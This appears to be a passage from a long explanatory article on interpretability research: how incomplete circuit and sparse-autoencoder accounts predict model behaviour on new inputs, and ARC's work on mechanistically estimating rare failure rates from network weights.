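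The study also found that a variable can control a model's answer but be a poor guide to whether the answer is correct. In some layers of gpt-oss, swapping the verdict variable changed the model's verdict as intended more than 90% of the time, but value probing in those layers predicted errors no better than reading random directions. Value probing did better in layers where the swaps worked only 54–64% of the time.

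In image recognition, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, predicted which models would cope best with a new style of picture. They compared 48 classifiers on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. For each model, they extracted a circuit for every kind of object in each of three familiar styles, and calculated

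score = (average similarity of circuits for the same object) − (average similarity of circuits for different objects)

where each comparison is between two styles. A model scores well if it recognises a dog in much the same way in photographs and cartoons, but uses a different circuit for a guitar. The ranking by this score had a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking by accuracy on the fourth style. Accuracy on the familiar styles managed 0.73, and a method based on agreement between models, which also needed unlabelled images in the new style, managed 0.72.

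The method worked without anyone understanding what the circuits did, so this is evidence for the value of internal structure more than of explanations. The method needs several familiar styles, and with only one, the correlation fell to between 0.39 and 0.52. The models also clustered by training method, so the score may succeed partly by detecting how a model was trained, which its developer already knows. Banerjee and colleagues warn that a high score shows that a model's circuits stay the same across styles but doesn't show that any particular answer is right.

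### A public contest

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition, launched in July 2026, that tests similar methods on much harder problems. Entrants must predict whether a language model that has correctly solved an olympiad-level mathematics problem will still succeed when the organisers change the problem. Some changes only rename the variables, add typing errors or insert irrelevant information. Others remove a premise, so the model has to detect that the problem no longer has a solution.

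Changes like these can make strong models fail. In examples the organisers chose, rewording one problem cut GPT-5.2's success rate from 100% to 60%, and adding typing errors to another cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%. These examples don't show how common such failures are.

Štefánik and colleagues tested two simple predictors on a model with eight billion weights. A probe of the model's internal activity was right 58% of the time, and a classifier based on its confidence while reasoning was right 69% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The two scores varied by 7.5 and 10 percentage points respectively between rounds of testing, so it is uncertain whether the classifier is better. The probe learned to recognise patterns without anyone working out what they did, so it was not a mechanistic account.

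Entrants in the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* may use a model's weights, its internal activity or statistics about its outputs. A method that uses only outputs could therefore win, which makes the contest a fair comparison between evidence from a model's internals and evidence from its outputs. The organisers planned about 240 test cases, but these come from only 30 problems and at least eight models, so a few unusual problems could affect the ranking. According to the Fields Model Initiative's website for the challenge, a workshop will follow on 11 December 2026.

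### Should interpretation count as evaluation?

Lee and colleagues argue that an incomplete account should predict behaviour on new inputs better than outputs do, provided its claims meet three standards. Each claim must be falsifiable, meaning that a test could prove it wrong. It must be reproducible, which includes holding up when the inputs change. And it must predict what the model will do under specified conditions before anyone has checked.

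One proposed use of an incomplete account is to help researchers choose behavioural tests. In an example of a translation model trained only on male doctors, researchers might notice that the model's internal representations of gender and profession overlap. They could then write test sentences about female doctors, even if nobody had yet suspected a bias. Researchers would use the account to identify a likely failure, then check the model's outputs to see whether it happens.

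Lee and colleagues assess four families of current methods, including sparse autoencoders and probes, and find that none clearly satisfies all three of their standards. They judge that studies of attention patterns fail all three, because describing such patterns often just restates what a model does without adding a claim that could turn out to be wrong.

But Li and colleagues used attention patterns to predict how the bracket models would treat new strings. They predicted that models with a certain kind of head would follow the nesting rule, and checked this against each model's behaviour. So whether an interpretation is predictive depends at least as much on the claim researchers draw from it as on the method they use.

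## What can the unexplained part of a network do on new inputs?

An incomplete account of a network predicts its behaviour only while the omitted part does nothing unexpected. The sealed box in the half-opened adding machine might add small disturbances that cancel out over many sums. It might hold the fault that causes the machine's errors, or a second adding routine that takes over when the main one breaks. It might also hold a mechanism that stays idle on three-digit numbers and starts up on four-digit ones. In an office that adds four-digit numbers, the small disturbances would hardly matter, but the idle mechanism could determine every answer. Knowing that the box makes up 10% of the machine doesn't show which of these it contains.

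### Noise that averages out

The effects of a network's unexplained parts could largely cancel out because there are so many of them. Suppose that 10,000 parts each raise or lower the score of an answer by 0.01. If the directions of their effects are independent, the total is typically about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. If they all have the same direction, the total is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. The unexplained parts could therefore look like harmless noise on familiar inputs but have a large effect on a new kind of input that shifts many of them in the same direction.

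Some evidence suggests that much of the unexplained part of a network does little on ordinary text. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied worked almost as well on average without its weakest 92.2% of neuron activations. But the best-studied unexplained part, the activity that sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct, doesn't behave like random noise.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) recounts an early test by Gurnee, in which replacing a model's activity with an autoencoder's reconstruction damaged its predictions more than replacing it with a random point equally far from the original. Two later studies instead moved the activity the same distance in the direction that separates two real pieces of text, and this did about as much damage as the reconstruction. The reconstruction errors are therefore less unusual than they first seemed,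 though still more harmful than random noise of the same size.

Engels and colleagues also found that the errors are partly predictable. In three open models, they tried to predict each error from a weighted sum of the numbers in the original activity. Depending on the autoencoder and layer, this explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the errors, and usually 70–95% of the variation in their size. Large autoencoders mostly did poorly on the same passages as small ones. In the middle layers, the part of the error that the weighted sums could not predict stayed roughly constant as the autoencoders grew, so larger ones may not remove it.

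The researchers suspect that this persistent part of the error contains few features that a bigger autoencoder would learn. If so, some of the error may come from the autoencoder rather than the model. It still matters to anyone who uses the autoencoder's account of the model, because both parts of the error made the model's predictions worse, roughly in proportion to their size.

The explained part of a network can also depend on activity that the explanation fails to reconstruct. *what is the functional role of sae errors*, a forum post with preliminary results, examines how Gemma-2 2B chooses a verb after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". In all but the last two layers, the researchers replaced the unreconstructed activity at the last word with its average, and faithfulness fell to 0.13. It rose to roughly 0.8 when they then restored the original values of about 25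 named features in one of two middle layers. So the unreconstructed activity normally seems to help compute features that researchers can name.

The errors seem to carry information about the sentence, because copying in the errors from a sentence with a different subject raised the score of the other verb form. A reader of the post suggested instead that removing the errors gives later layers an unnatural input they can't process, but this probably isn't the full explanation.

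### The computation behind the errors

Researchers usually build circuits to explain how a model gets answers right. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) asked whether the same circuits explain its mistakes. They generated 100,000 sentences like the one about Mary, John and the drink, and GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of them. They then tested the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand and circuits from three automated methods. In the main test, they replaced the output of everything outside the circuit with its average.

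All of these circuits made the same choice as the model on 97.3–99.5% of the sentences that the model got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. There were only two names to choose from, so guessing at random would have reproduced half of the errors. The hand-built circuit, which had a faithfulness of 0.956, reproduced 15.2% of them and gave the right name in the other 84.8%.

An average over all the sentences hides this. In a later test, the model got 225 of 26,000 sentences wrong. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model on the other 25,775, or 99.1%, without reproducing a single error. The hand-built circuit agreed with the model on only about 98.6%. Its error rate of 0.8% was close to the model's 0.9%, but only 32 of its roughly 200 errors were on sentences the model also got wrong. The circuit would therefore give a nearly correct estimate of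 the model's error rate on these sentences but miss most of the ones the model gets wrong.

To find the missing computation, Zhang and colleagues searched for omitted attention heads that would reproduce the model's errors without changing its right answers. They added 63 combinations of a head and a position in the sentence. On the 26,000 sentences, which were not used in the search, the share of errors reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on the model's right answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Overall agreement rose by only 0.1 percentage points, so the average hardly shows the improvement.

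Adding random heads in a similar arrangement reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. Raising the wrong name's score by a fixed amount, chosen to lose about as many right answers, reproduced 20%. The improvement therefore depended on which heads the researchers restored. On a further 5,200 sentences, agreement on right answers fell somewhat more, by 0.85 percentage points.

The restored heads also helped explain many of the mistakes. In one sentence, Sara and Courtney had gone to the hospital and Courtney "gave a bone to" somebody. The model answered "Courtney" instead of "Sara". Some of the 26 heads in the original circuit normally make the model less likely to repeat the giver's name. The restored heads passed on information about the object, here the bone, which changed what those heads did. Zhang and colleagues replaced this information with what it would have been if the object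 had been a snack. The extended circuit then gave the right name in 107 of the 137 sentences where it had reproduced the model's error and the original circuit had not.

In a second route, five heads in the first layer changed how the model represented the right name and made later heads less likely to retrieve it. Copying in this change alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

The object's identity doesn't affect who receives it, so the original account gives no reason to expect more errors with some objects than with others. A user whose sentences mention different objects could still see a different error rate. Zhang and colleagues didn't work out which property of the objects matters, so their account can't yet predict that rate.

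Circuits may reproduce errors less often because errors tend to be close calls, which any small inaccuracy in a circuit could reverse. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with right answers that the model had chosen by an equally narrow margin. This removed some of the gaps. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections in Llama-3.1 8B reproduced 80.0% of all the right answers, 46.7% of the close ones and 54.9% of the errors. On an easier set, circuits for Gemma-2 2B at several sizes still did 15–21 percentage points worse on errors than on close right answers. On the sentences with names, the hand-built circuit reproduced 94.9% of the close right answers and 14.8% of the errors, so narrow margins can't explain its failure.

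Some circuits did reproduce errors. Zhang and colleagues studied a four-layer model that fills in documentation for computer code by choosing from 14 possible names. The model was wrong on 35% of the examples. One circuit found by an automated method reproduced 69.4% of these errors and 65.6% of the right answers. In other cases, the gap between the two rates narrowed only because the circuit got worse at reproducing right answers.

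Including many errors in the data used to find a circuit didn't guarantee that the circuit would reproduce errors well either. Gemma was wrong on 38% of the harder science questions used to find its circuits, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 54.4% of its errors on the test, compared with 80.3% of its right answers. For the sentences with names, the researchers also tried giving errors half of the total weight when building a circuit. This raised the share of errors reproduced from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on right answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

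### Backup components

Wang and colleagues found that other heads take over when researchers ablate the heads that copy the name into GPT-2 small's answer. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) later measured this effect. Removing the three main heads reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29 points, while the combined contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as removing each one separately did in total.

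Gong and colleagues also proved that while the main mechanism is working, a fully inactive backup can be impossible to distinguish from an irrelevant component. Suppose a machine uses a lookup table, and uses a carrying routine only if the table is missing. Disconnecting the routine has no effect while the table is there, and neither does disconnecting a decorative lamp, so the two can be told apart only after the table is removed.

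One method for finding backup heads measures the effect of ablating each head, both in the intact model and after the main heads are removed, and looks for heads whose effect grows. It ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. Adding the method's top eight heads to an account that covered only the main circuit cut the account's error from 0.47 to 0.24 when predicting the effect of removing the main heads.

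The method works only if researchers already know which components to remove. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, its ranking of the name-copying backups was worse than chance. In tests on a wider range of mechanisms, the method's scores mostly pointed in the right direction but correlated only weakly with how much each head compensated (average rank correlation 0.12).

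Researchers disagree about whether backups are inactive in the first place. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of what looks like a backup switching on is a component that was already pushing against the main signal. They describe its contribution to the right answer as

contribution = b + γλ

where λ is the strength of the main signal: 1 normally, 0 when researchers remove it and −1 when they reverse it. The baseline b and the slope γ are fixed for each component. If b = 1 and γ = −2, the component contributes −1 in the intact model, +1 without the main signal and +3 when the signal is reversed. A researcher who compared only the intact and ablated models would see it change from opposing the right answer to supporting it, even though it had followed the same rule throughout.

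Ahmad and colleagues tested this by having four models with seven to nine billion weights judge whether statements were true or false. Of 81 components that could receive the main signal, 68 responded to it in this way, and 52 of those opposed it. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the components' contributions at two intermediate strengths, with a typical error of 9% of each component's range.

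This would make it easier to predict how backups respond. The size of a component's slope correlated with how closely its weights matched those of the main component. But the straight line held only for signal strengths in the normal range. When Ahmad and colleagues pushed the signal beyond a full reversal, the response levelled off. The rule could therefore fail on a new input that produced an unusually strong signal.

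In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten name-handling heads that the experiment could reach followed the rule, and all seven opposed the main signal. Earlier work suggests this is only part of the explanation. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributed 39% of the compensation to two heads that oppose the main heads, but found that other backup heads showed no large opposition beforehand and worked differently. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) also found compensation across ordinary training text, though it was imperfect and noisy.

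Some mechanisms have no obvious backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) examined four models' circuits for distinguishing living things from objects. The researchers removed the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 from each model and searched the rest for a replacement. The best replacements had a faithfulness close to zero. The researchers acknowledge that the search could have missed a backup spread over a great many connections.

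A backup mechanism can correct answers that the main mechanism would get wrong, but it can also follow a different rule and make different errors. These experiments ablated parts of the network but used familiar inputs, so they don't show whether an unfamiliar input would also cause the backup to take over.

### Mechanisms that familiar inputs don't trigger

The bracket models that judged new strings by their first symbol are direct evidence of a mechanism that took over only on new inputs. Such a mechanism is harder to find than a backup, which researchers can expose by removing the component it replaces. To find a mechanism that responds to an unfamiliar input, they need that input or a way to recognise the mechanism without it.

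Current tools are also likely to miss mechanisms that rarely act. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial network activity from 3,200 known features, so they could check which ones an autoencoder found. The most common features were active in about one sample in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Four types of autoencoder each reconstructed about 71% of the variance in this activity, but three found only 7–9% of the features, almost all common ones. The fourth found 43%.

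Learning a rare feature improves an autoencoder's score too little to notice. If all features are equally strong, one that is active in one sample in 300,000 accounts for about one six-millionth of the total variance. But in a new population where that feature is always active, it would account for about 5% of the squared size of the activity.

The artificial features may not resemble those in real models, where nobody has a complete list to check against. But Korznikov and colleagues also ran standard tests on real models, and properly trained autoencoders scored nearly the same as versions with important parts fixed at random. For how easy the features were to interpret, the trained autoencoders averaged 0.90 and the partly random ones 0.87. A good score on such tests is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses.

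Even features that an autoencoder finds can appear weaker than they are. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a mathematical example with three features, of strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The weakest has its own direction, while the other two share theirs with other features. The autoencoder assigns them strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the weakest feature looks the most important and the feature with strength 0.8 disappears.

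The unexplained part can also grow when the input becomes unusual, as it did when Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the spelling of a request for malware. The forum post on autoencoder errors notes that unexplained activity often has more influence when prompts are complex, rare or out-of-distribution.

Researchers can make an account more trustworthy by looking for the inputs on which it does worst. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) did this for three published circuits and calculated how many examples are enough to bound the gap between circuit and model on all but a small share of inputs. By the arithmetic behind the rule of three, the gap on at least 99% of inputs is, with 95% confidence, no larger than the largest gap among 299 independent examples. But this bound applies only to the population the examples came from, and an unfamiliar input may trigger something in the model that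 none of the 299 did.

### When the remainder decides the answer

Suppose a network chooses between a right and a wrong answer by comparing their scores, and the explained part always favours the right answer by 5 points. The network makes a mistake only if the unexplained part favours the wrong answer by more than 5 points.

In a noisy network, the unexplained part randomly adds 3 points to the right answer's lead or subtracts 3 on every input. In a quiet network, it subtracts 20 points from that lead on one in 10,000 familiar inputs and has no effect on the rest. The average squared size of the unexplained part is 9 in the noisy network and 0.04 in the quiet one.

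By that measure, the noisy network's remainder is 225 times as large as the quiet network's, yet the noisy network never makes a mistake, provided that 3 points is a real limit and not just the most anyone has seen. The quiet network gets one familiar input in 10,000 wrong, but it will get half of a new user's inputs wrong if half of them trigger its remainder.

The size of the unexplained part therefore matters less than whether it can outweigh the explained part. When Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads from GPT-2 small, the remaining components still produced 89% of the right name's lead, so anyone who understood only those three heads would have badly misjudged what the network could do without them. To predict behaviour on new inputs, researchers must assume something about how far the unexplained part can change the scores. They can treat it as random and estimate how often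 it will outweigh the explained part, or assume the worst and try to prove that it never will.

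## Can an incomplete account estimate failures too rare to find by testing?

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, start by treating the unexplained part of a network as random. They want to produce mechanistic estimates, which are quantities, such as an error rate, deduced from a network's structure instead of inferred from sampled outputs. If this worked for large models, developers could estimate a model's rate of catastrophic failure before any such failure occurred.

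ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes the intended use of such estimates. A developer builds a detector that labels each output as catastrophic or harmless. The developer then searches for kinds of input that make catastrophic outputs more likely and trains the model to avoid those outputs. Both steps require estimating the probability of a catastrophic output on a given kind of input, which random sampling can do only if such outputs are common enough to appear in the sample.

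### Three one-in-a-million events

Suppose that an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and the structure of the model and the detector shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Measuring that probability by direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸ samples. ARC needs only about three million, a million for each of three conditions, because it can multiply their separate probabilities.

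A million samples per condition is a bare minimum. A one-in-a-million event doesn't appear in a million samples 37% of the time, and if any of the three conditions never appeared, the estimate would be zero. With 100 million samples per condition, the estimate would typically be within about 17% of the truth and would still need billions of times fewer samples than direct counting.

The saving depends entirely on the conditions being independent. Suppose that one input in a billion contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, that makes all three conditions hold at once. The true rate of catastrophe is then at least 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate. The three million sampled inputs would probably not include the trigger, since the chance that they do is only 0.3%. The trigger also causes just one in a thousand occurrences of each condition, so it hardly changes their separate probabilities.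 A tester would need about a billion samples to see the three conditions coincide once.

To trust the figure of 10⁻¹⁸, a developer would have to rule out shared triggers down to roughly that probability. Testing can't do this. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to assuming that separate systems fail independently. The evidence has to come from the network's structure, and from nearly all of it, because a trigger could act through any part the account omits.

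A less complete account supports a weaker figure. If the developer knows only that a catastrophe requires all three conditions, the catastrophe can't be more common than the rarest of them, so its rate is at most one in a million, whether or not the conditions are independent.

Independence can also fail without any hidden trigger, because it depends on the mix of inputs as well as on the network. Suppose that 1% of inputs are difficult, and that on these each of the three conditions holds one time in 10,000, independently of the others. On the other 99%, the conditions never hold. Each condition still holds for one input in a million overall, but all three coincide on 0.01 × (10⁻⁴)³ = 10⁻¹⁴ of inputs, which is 10,000 times the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸. For a new user who sends only difficult inputs, the rate is 10⁻¹².

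### The matching sampling principle

ARC handles such errors by starting from a simple assumption and correcting it when an explanation of the network's structure gives a reason to. For example, suppose a circuit takes three fair coin flips and outputs 1 if the first and second are both heads and the second and third are both heads. Treating the two pairs as independent gives a probability of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 that the circuit outputs 1. The true probability is 1/8, because the circuit outputs 1 exactly when all three flips are heads. Given an explanation that the pairs share the second flip, an algorithm can correct the estimate without running the circuit.

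The explanation doesn't have to make sense to a person. ARC expects it to be a formal description that may be as large as the network and just as hard to read. An algorithm would use it to calculate the estimate. ARC contrasts this with most interpretability research, which looks for partial explanations that people can understand.

ARC conjectures that a good enough explanation always exists, and calls this the matching sampling principle. In symbols, M is a type of network, θ its weights, π an explanation and G an estimating algorithm. Each input has two parts: a context c, which G receives, and a remainder x, over which G must estimate the average output. According to the principle, every type of network has a suitable G, and every θ has an explanation π that is at most a fixed multiple of the size of θ, such that for every ε > 0:

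- **Time:** G takes at most a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network on 1/ε² inputs.
- **Accuracy:** E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]], where E is an average and Var a variance over the variable in the subscript.
- **Method:** G is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the average squared error from running the network on 1/ε² random samples. The inequality means that deduction with a good explanation should be at least as accurate as sampling with about the same amount of computing. The context is needed because an explanation could otherwise satisfy the principle by simply stating the answer.

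ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it illustrates the idea with a network that takes strings of *n* bits. A crude analysis suggests that the network's average output is 0, but the network then outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling estimates the average as 1 by induction from those inputs to the rest. A mechanistic estimator works by deduction, and the crude analysis gives no reason to think that the other inputs also produce 1. It therefore counts only the 100 known cases and returns 100/2ⁿ, which is less than one in ten million for 30-bit inputs.

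If an output of 1 meant a failure, this estimate would be badly wrong for a network that always fails. ARC answers that such a network must have a short explanation, and that the estimator would give the right answer if it had that explanation. But an estimate based on an incomplete explanation can then be far too low. A developer could run the 100 tests separately and take any conflict with the estimate as a sign that the explanation is missing something. That check would work for common failures, but the estimate is most needed for failures too rare to turn up in tests, and the check would not work for those.

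An estimator that is only as accurate as sampling wouldn't help with rare failures. If a failure has a small probability *p*, the typical error from *N* samples is about √(*p*/*N*). For a one-in-a-million failure and 10,000 samples, that is 10⁻⁵, or ten times the failure's probability, so always guessing zero would be more accurate. ARC hopes that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would do much better than sampling on trained networks, because trained networks have more structure to use.

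A good explanation might exist but be impossible to find. ARC therefore proposes building the explanation while the network trains, using computing time proportional to that of the training. An ARC researcher gave a reason for this in June 2026. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be disguised so thoroughly that nobody could learn anything from its finished code except which outputs it gives for which inputs. If someone disguised a network's weights this way, studying them afterwards would be hopeless, but an observer who had followed the training might still know what structure they contain.

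### Reading an error rate off the weights

In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a set of very small networks on which other researchers could try to produce mechanistic estimates. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights, compared with billions in a language model. The ones ARC has studied longest read a list of numbers one at a time and then give the position of the second-largest.

The smallest of these has ten weights and handles lists of two, so it only has to find the smaller number. On random numbers from a standard bell curve, it makes about one mistake in 13,000. ARC deduced that rate from the weights:

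1. Each pair of numbers (x₀, x₁) is a point on a plane. The way the network is built divides the plane into six wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge, the answer depends on whether a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ is positive or negative, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that differ between wedges.
2. In four of the wedges, the relative sizes of a₀ and a₁ guarantee the right answer.
3. The other two wedges contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the right answer changes. There, a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network changes its answer along a line that is very slightly tilted.
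4. The tilt is about 1/4,096 of a radian. The mistakes lie in two thin slivers between the tilted line and the correct one, with a total angle of 1/2,048 of a radian. A full circle is 2π radians and the inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate is 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000.

This took a handful of arithmetic operations, whereas measuring the rate as precisely by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

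The next network has 32 weights, handles lists of three and is right 98.5% of the time. It has so many regions that checking each one would not be a satisfactory explanation, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks. The resulting estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling, and ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network.

A third network, with 432 weights, handles lists of ten and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC found clear roles for five of its 16 neurons. Three roughly track the largest number so far, leaving out one recent number, and two compare the latest number with the largest so far. Leaving numbers out can identify the second-largest. In the list 3, 9, 5, the maximum stays at 9 if you leave out the 3 or the 5, but falls to 5 if you leave out the 9. ARC used this idea to design by hand a larger network that is right 99% of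 the time.

But most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have many strong connections to one another, and ARC could not match them to the parts of its own design. It also could not account for the errors in its approximate descriptions of the five neurons. These descriptions are partial understanding, but they did not produce an estimate of the network's accuracy as good as one from sampling. Running the network on 10,000 random lists would give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

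ARC invited other researchers to find a mechanistic method that matches sampling on this network. No published method appears to have done so by early December 2026. ARC acknowledged in its June post that there was not yet one non-trivial case in which it fully understood how to turn a network's structure into a better estimate.

### Surprise accounting

ARC also has a method for judging whether an explanation is complete, called surprise accounting, which measures coincidences in bits. A check that had a one-in-two chance of coming out as it did adds one bit, and a check that had a one-in-2ᵏ chance adds *k* bits. The total includes the surprise from the checks used in the explanation and any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy given that explanation.

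For the network with ten weights, ARC counted as follows:

| Source of surprise | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the ten weights, and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1 | 14 |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in four wedges | 4 |
| Near-equality of a₀ and a₁ in two wedges, at 11 bits each | 22 |
| Surprise left in the error rate | about 0 |
| **Total** | **about 40** |

ARC defines a network as fully understood when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. Forty bits means picking one network out of about a trillion, and ARC thinks training plausibly did about that much selection. If an explanation needs more coincidences than training can account for, some of them probably share a cause that the explanation leaves out.

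The definition rules out explanations that only list cases. The number of regions grows exponentially with a network's depth, so checking them one by one in a deep network would take far more bits than the weights contain. The definition also measures what a partial account leaves out. An account that omitted the near-equality of a₀ and a₁ would need 22 fewer bits of checks, but the low error rate would be surprising by roughly the same amount.

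However, like faithfulness, the score depends on the inputs used to measure it, so an explanation could omit a mechanism that those inputs never trigger and still count as full understanding.

### Networks with random weights

ARC has made more progress with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method for estimating a particular network's average output without running it on any inputs. The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks in which every neuron in a layer receives the outputs of all the neurons in the previous layer. Their weights are random, and the average is taken over inputs made of independent random numbers from a standard bell curve.

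The method follows the statistics of the network's activity from layer to layer:

1. Start with the averages and variances of the inputs, which are known exactly.
2. Use the weights to calculate the averages, variances and correlations of the totals that reach the next layer.
3. Calculate how each neuron's fixed function changes these statistics. For example, suppose that a neuron outputs its total if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the totals follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399.
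4. Repeat until the last layer.

The statistics are called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure how far the activity departs from a bell-shaped distribution. In a network with *n* neurons per layer, tracking cumulants up to order *K* gives an average squared error roughly proportional to 1/*n*ᴷ, so the method is more accurate on wider networks.

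For networks of a fixed depth, Wu and colleagues proved that the best version of the method reaches a small error about *n* times faster than sampling. The proof assumes that each neuron's fixed function is a polynomial, but experiments with more common functions gave similar results. At a width of 256 neurons, the method outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers and 10–100 in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

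Wu and colleagues also tested the method on rare events. In networks with four hidden layers, they estimated the probability that a neuron's total in the last hidden layer would exceed 3. They gave random sampling a similar amount of computing, enough for 5,695 samples. Sampling becomes worse than always guessing zero once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,695. The mechanistic estimates were still within 30% for events 100 times rarer than that (about 1 in 570,000), and they beat every alternative in the study until the events were almost 10,000 times rarer.

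This is good evidence that someone can estimate the probability of a rare failure from a network's structure without seeing it happen. But the networks were untrained, and the method relies on that. In a wide random network, activity stays close to a bell-shaped distribution, so low-order cumulants capture most of what matters. Training can make particular higher-order relationships important, and the algorithm would need a way to select which ones to track. A layer of 256 neurons has about 2.8 million three-way relationships and 175 million four-way ones.

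Such a method could easily leave out the relationships that a hidden trigger creates. In the example with three one-in-a-million conditions, the trigger would give any two of them a correlation of only 0.001, but it would make the catastrophe a billion times more likely.

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Untrained networks are the base case, and the inductive step, which is still missing, is a way to update the estimate each time training changes the weights. Wu and colleagues tried training a small network to imitate a random one by minimising a mechanistic estimate of the difference between them. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may have become less reliable as the weights became less random.

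Depth is a problem even for random networks. In 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd ran a contest to estimate the average activity of random networks by any method within a fixed computing budget. The networks in the first phase were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best entries tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey, described methods that track cumulants as "closed as a competitor" at that depth.

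For the second phase, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep, partly to give cumulant methods a better chance. Before the phase closed in October, *Everything we tried* by 504aldo described a cumulant method that was in about tenth place on the public leaderboard.

### Trained language models

For language models, ARC has had more success choosing inputs cleverly than deducing results from the weights. In earlier work on small models, its researchers tried to estimate how often a model would produce a particular, very unlikely word, and importance sampling did best. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this research, reports that methods using a model's internals still beat ordinary random sampling.

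Importance sampling means testing a model on inputs that are more likely to cause the rare event, then correcting for how unusual those inputs are. Suppose one sum in a billion has a carry through nine columns. A tester generates 10,000 such sums, and the model gets 300 of them wrong. The error rate is 3%, so these sums contribute about 0.03 × 10⁻⁹ to the overall error rate, or 3 errors per 100 billion sums. With random sampling, the tester would need billions of sums to get even a few of these carries.

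Importance sampling can estimate how often a very rare failure occurs without an account of the mechanism behind it, if testers can find the inputs that cause it. Like a stress test, it misses failures on any kind of input that the testers don't generate.

Mechanistic estimates are a long way from working on the largest models. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 essay by ARC's executive director, gives the example of asking GPT-5.6 to solve randomly generated maths problems. Its success rate is easy to measure by running it, but nobody can predict it by analysing how the model works. The essay argues that this is also why nobody knows which changes to the inputs would make a network stop working.

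ARC's director bases its plan on two bets. The first is that the behaviour of every computation has a good explanation, and the second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. The director thinks the first is very likely true, gives the second less than a 50% chance, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

### Recalculating for new inputs

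When a mechanistic estimate works, it has a clear advantage over a behavioural record, because someone can recalculate it for a new population before testing the network on any inputs from that population. The network with ten weights, for example, can give the wrong answer when two numbers differ by less than about one part in 2,048. For numbers near 1,000, that is a gap of up to about 0.49, and the error can occur only when the numbers come in one of the two possible orders. If a user's numbers are uniformly distributed between 1,000 and 1,001, about 37% of the pairs are that close and in that order.

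The error rate therefore rises from 1 in 13,000 to more than 1 in 3. A test on 10,000 ordinary pairs would have a 46% chance of finding no mistakes. The calculation is possible because the account covers every region of the plane, including the slivers that ordinary inputs rarely reach. ARC's descriptions of five neurons in the network with 432 weights don't allow a similar calculation.

Recalculating also requires a description of the new inputs. A formula is enough for numbers from a bell curve, but not for photographs. For these, ARC suggests using a second network that turns random numbers into pictures, then analysing the two networks as one. The resulting error rate would cover only the pictures that the second network generates, so it would leave out fish under water if the network never generates them.

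For questions from real users, the description has to be learned from examples. ARC wants to avoid relying on samples, but argues in its June post that doing so is acceptable here, because training has optimised a model's weights to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, while nothing has optimised the data in that way. This argument is less convincing when users deliberately search for inputs that break a model.

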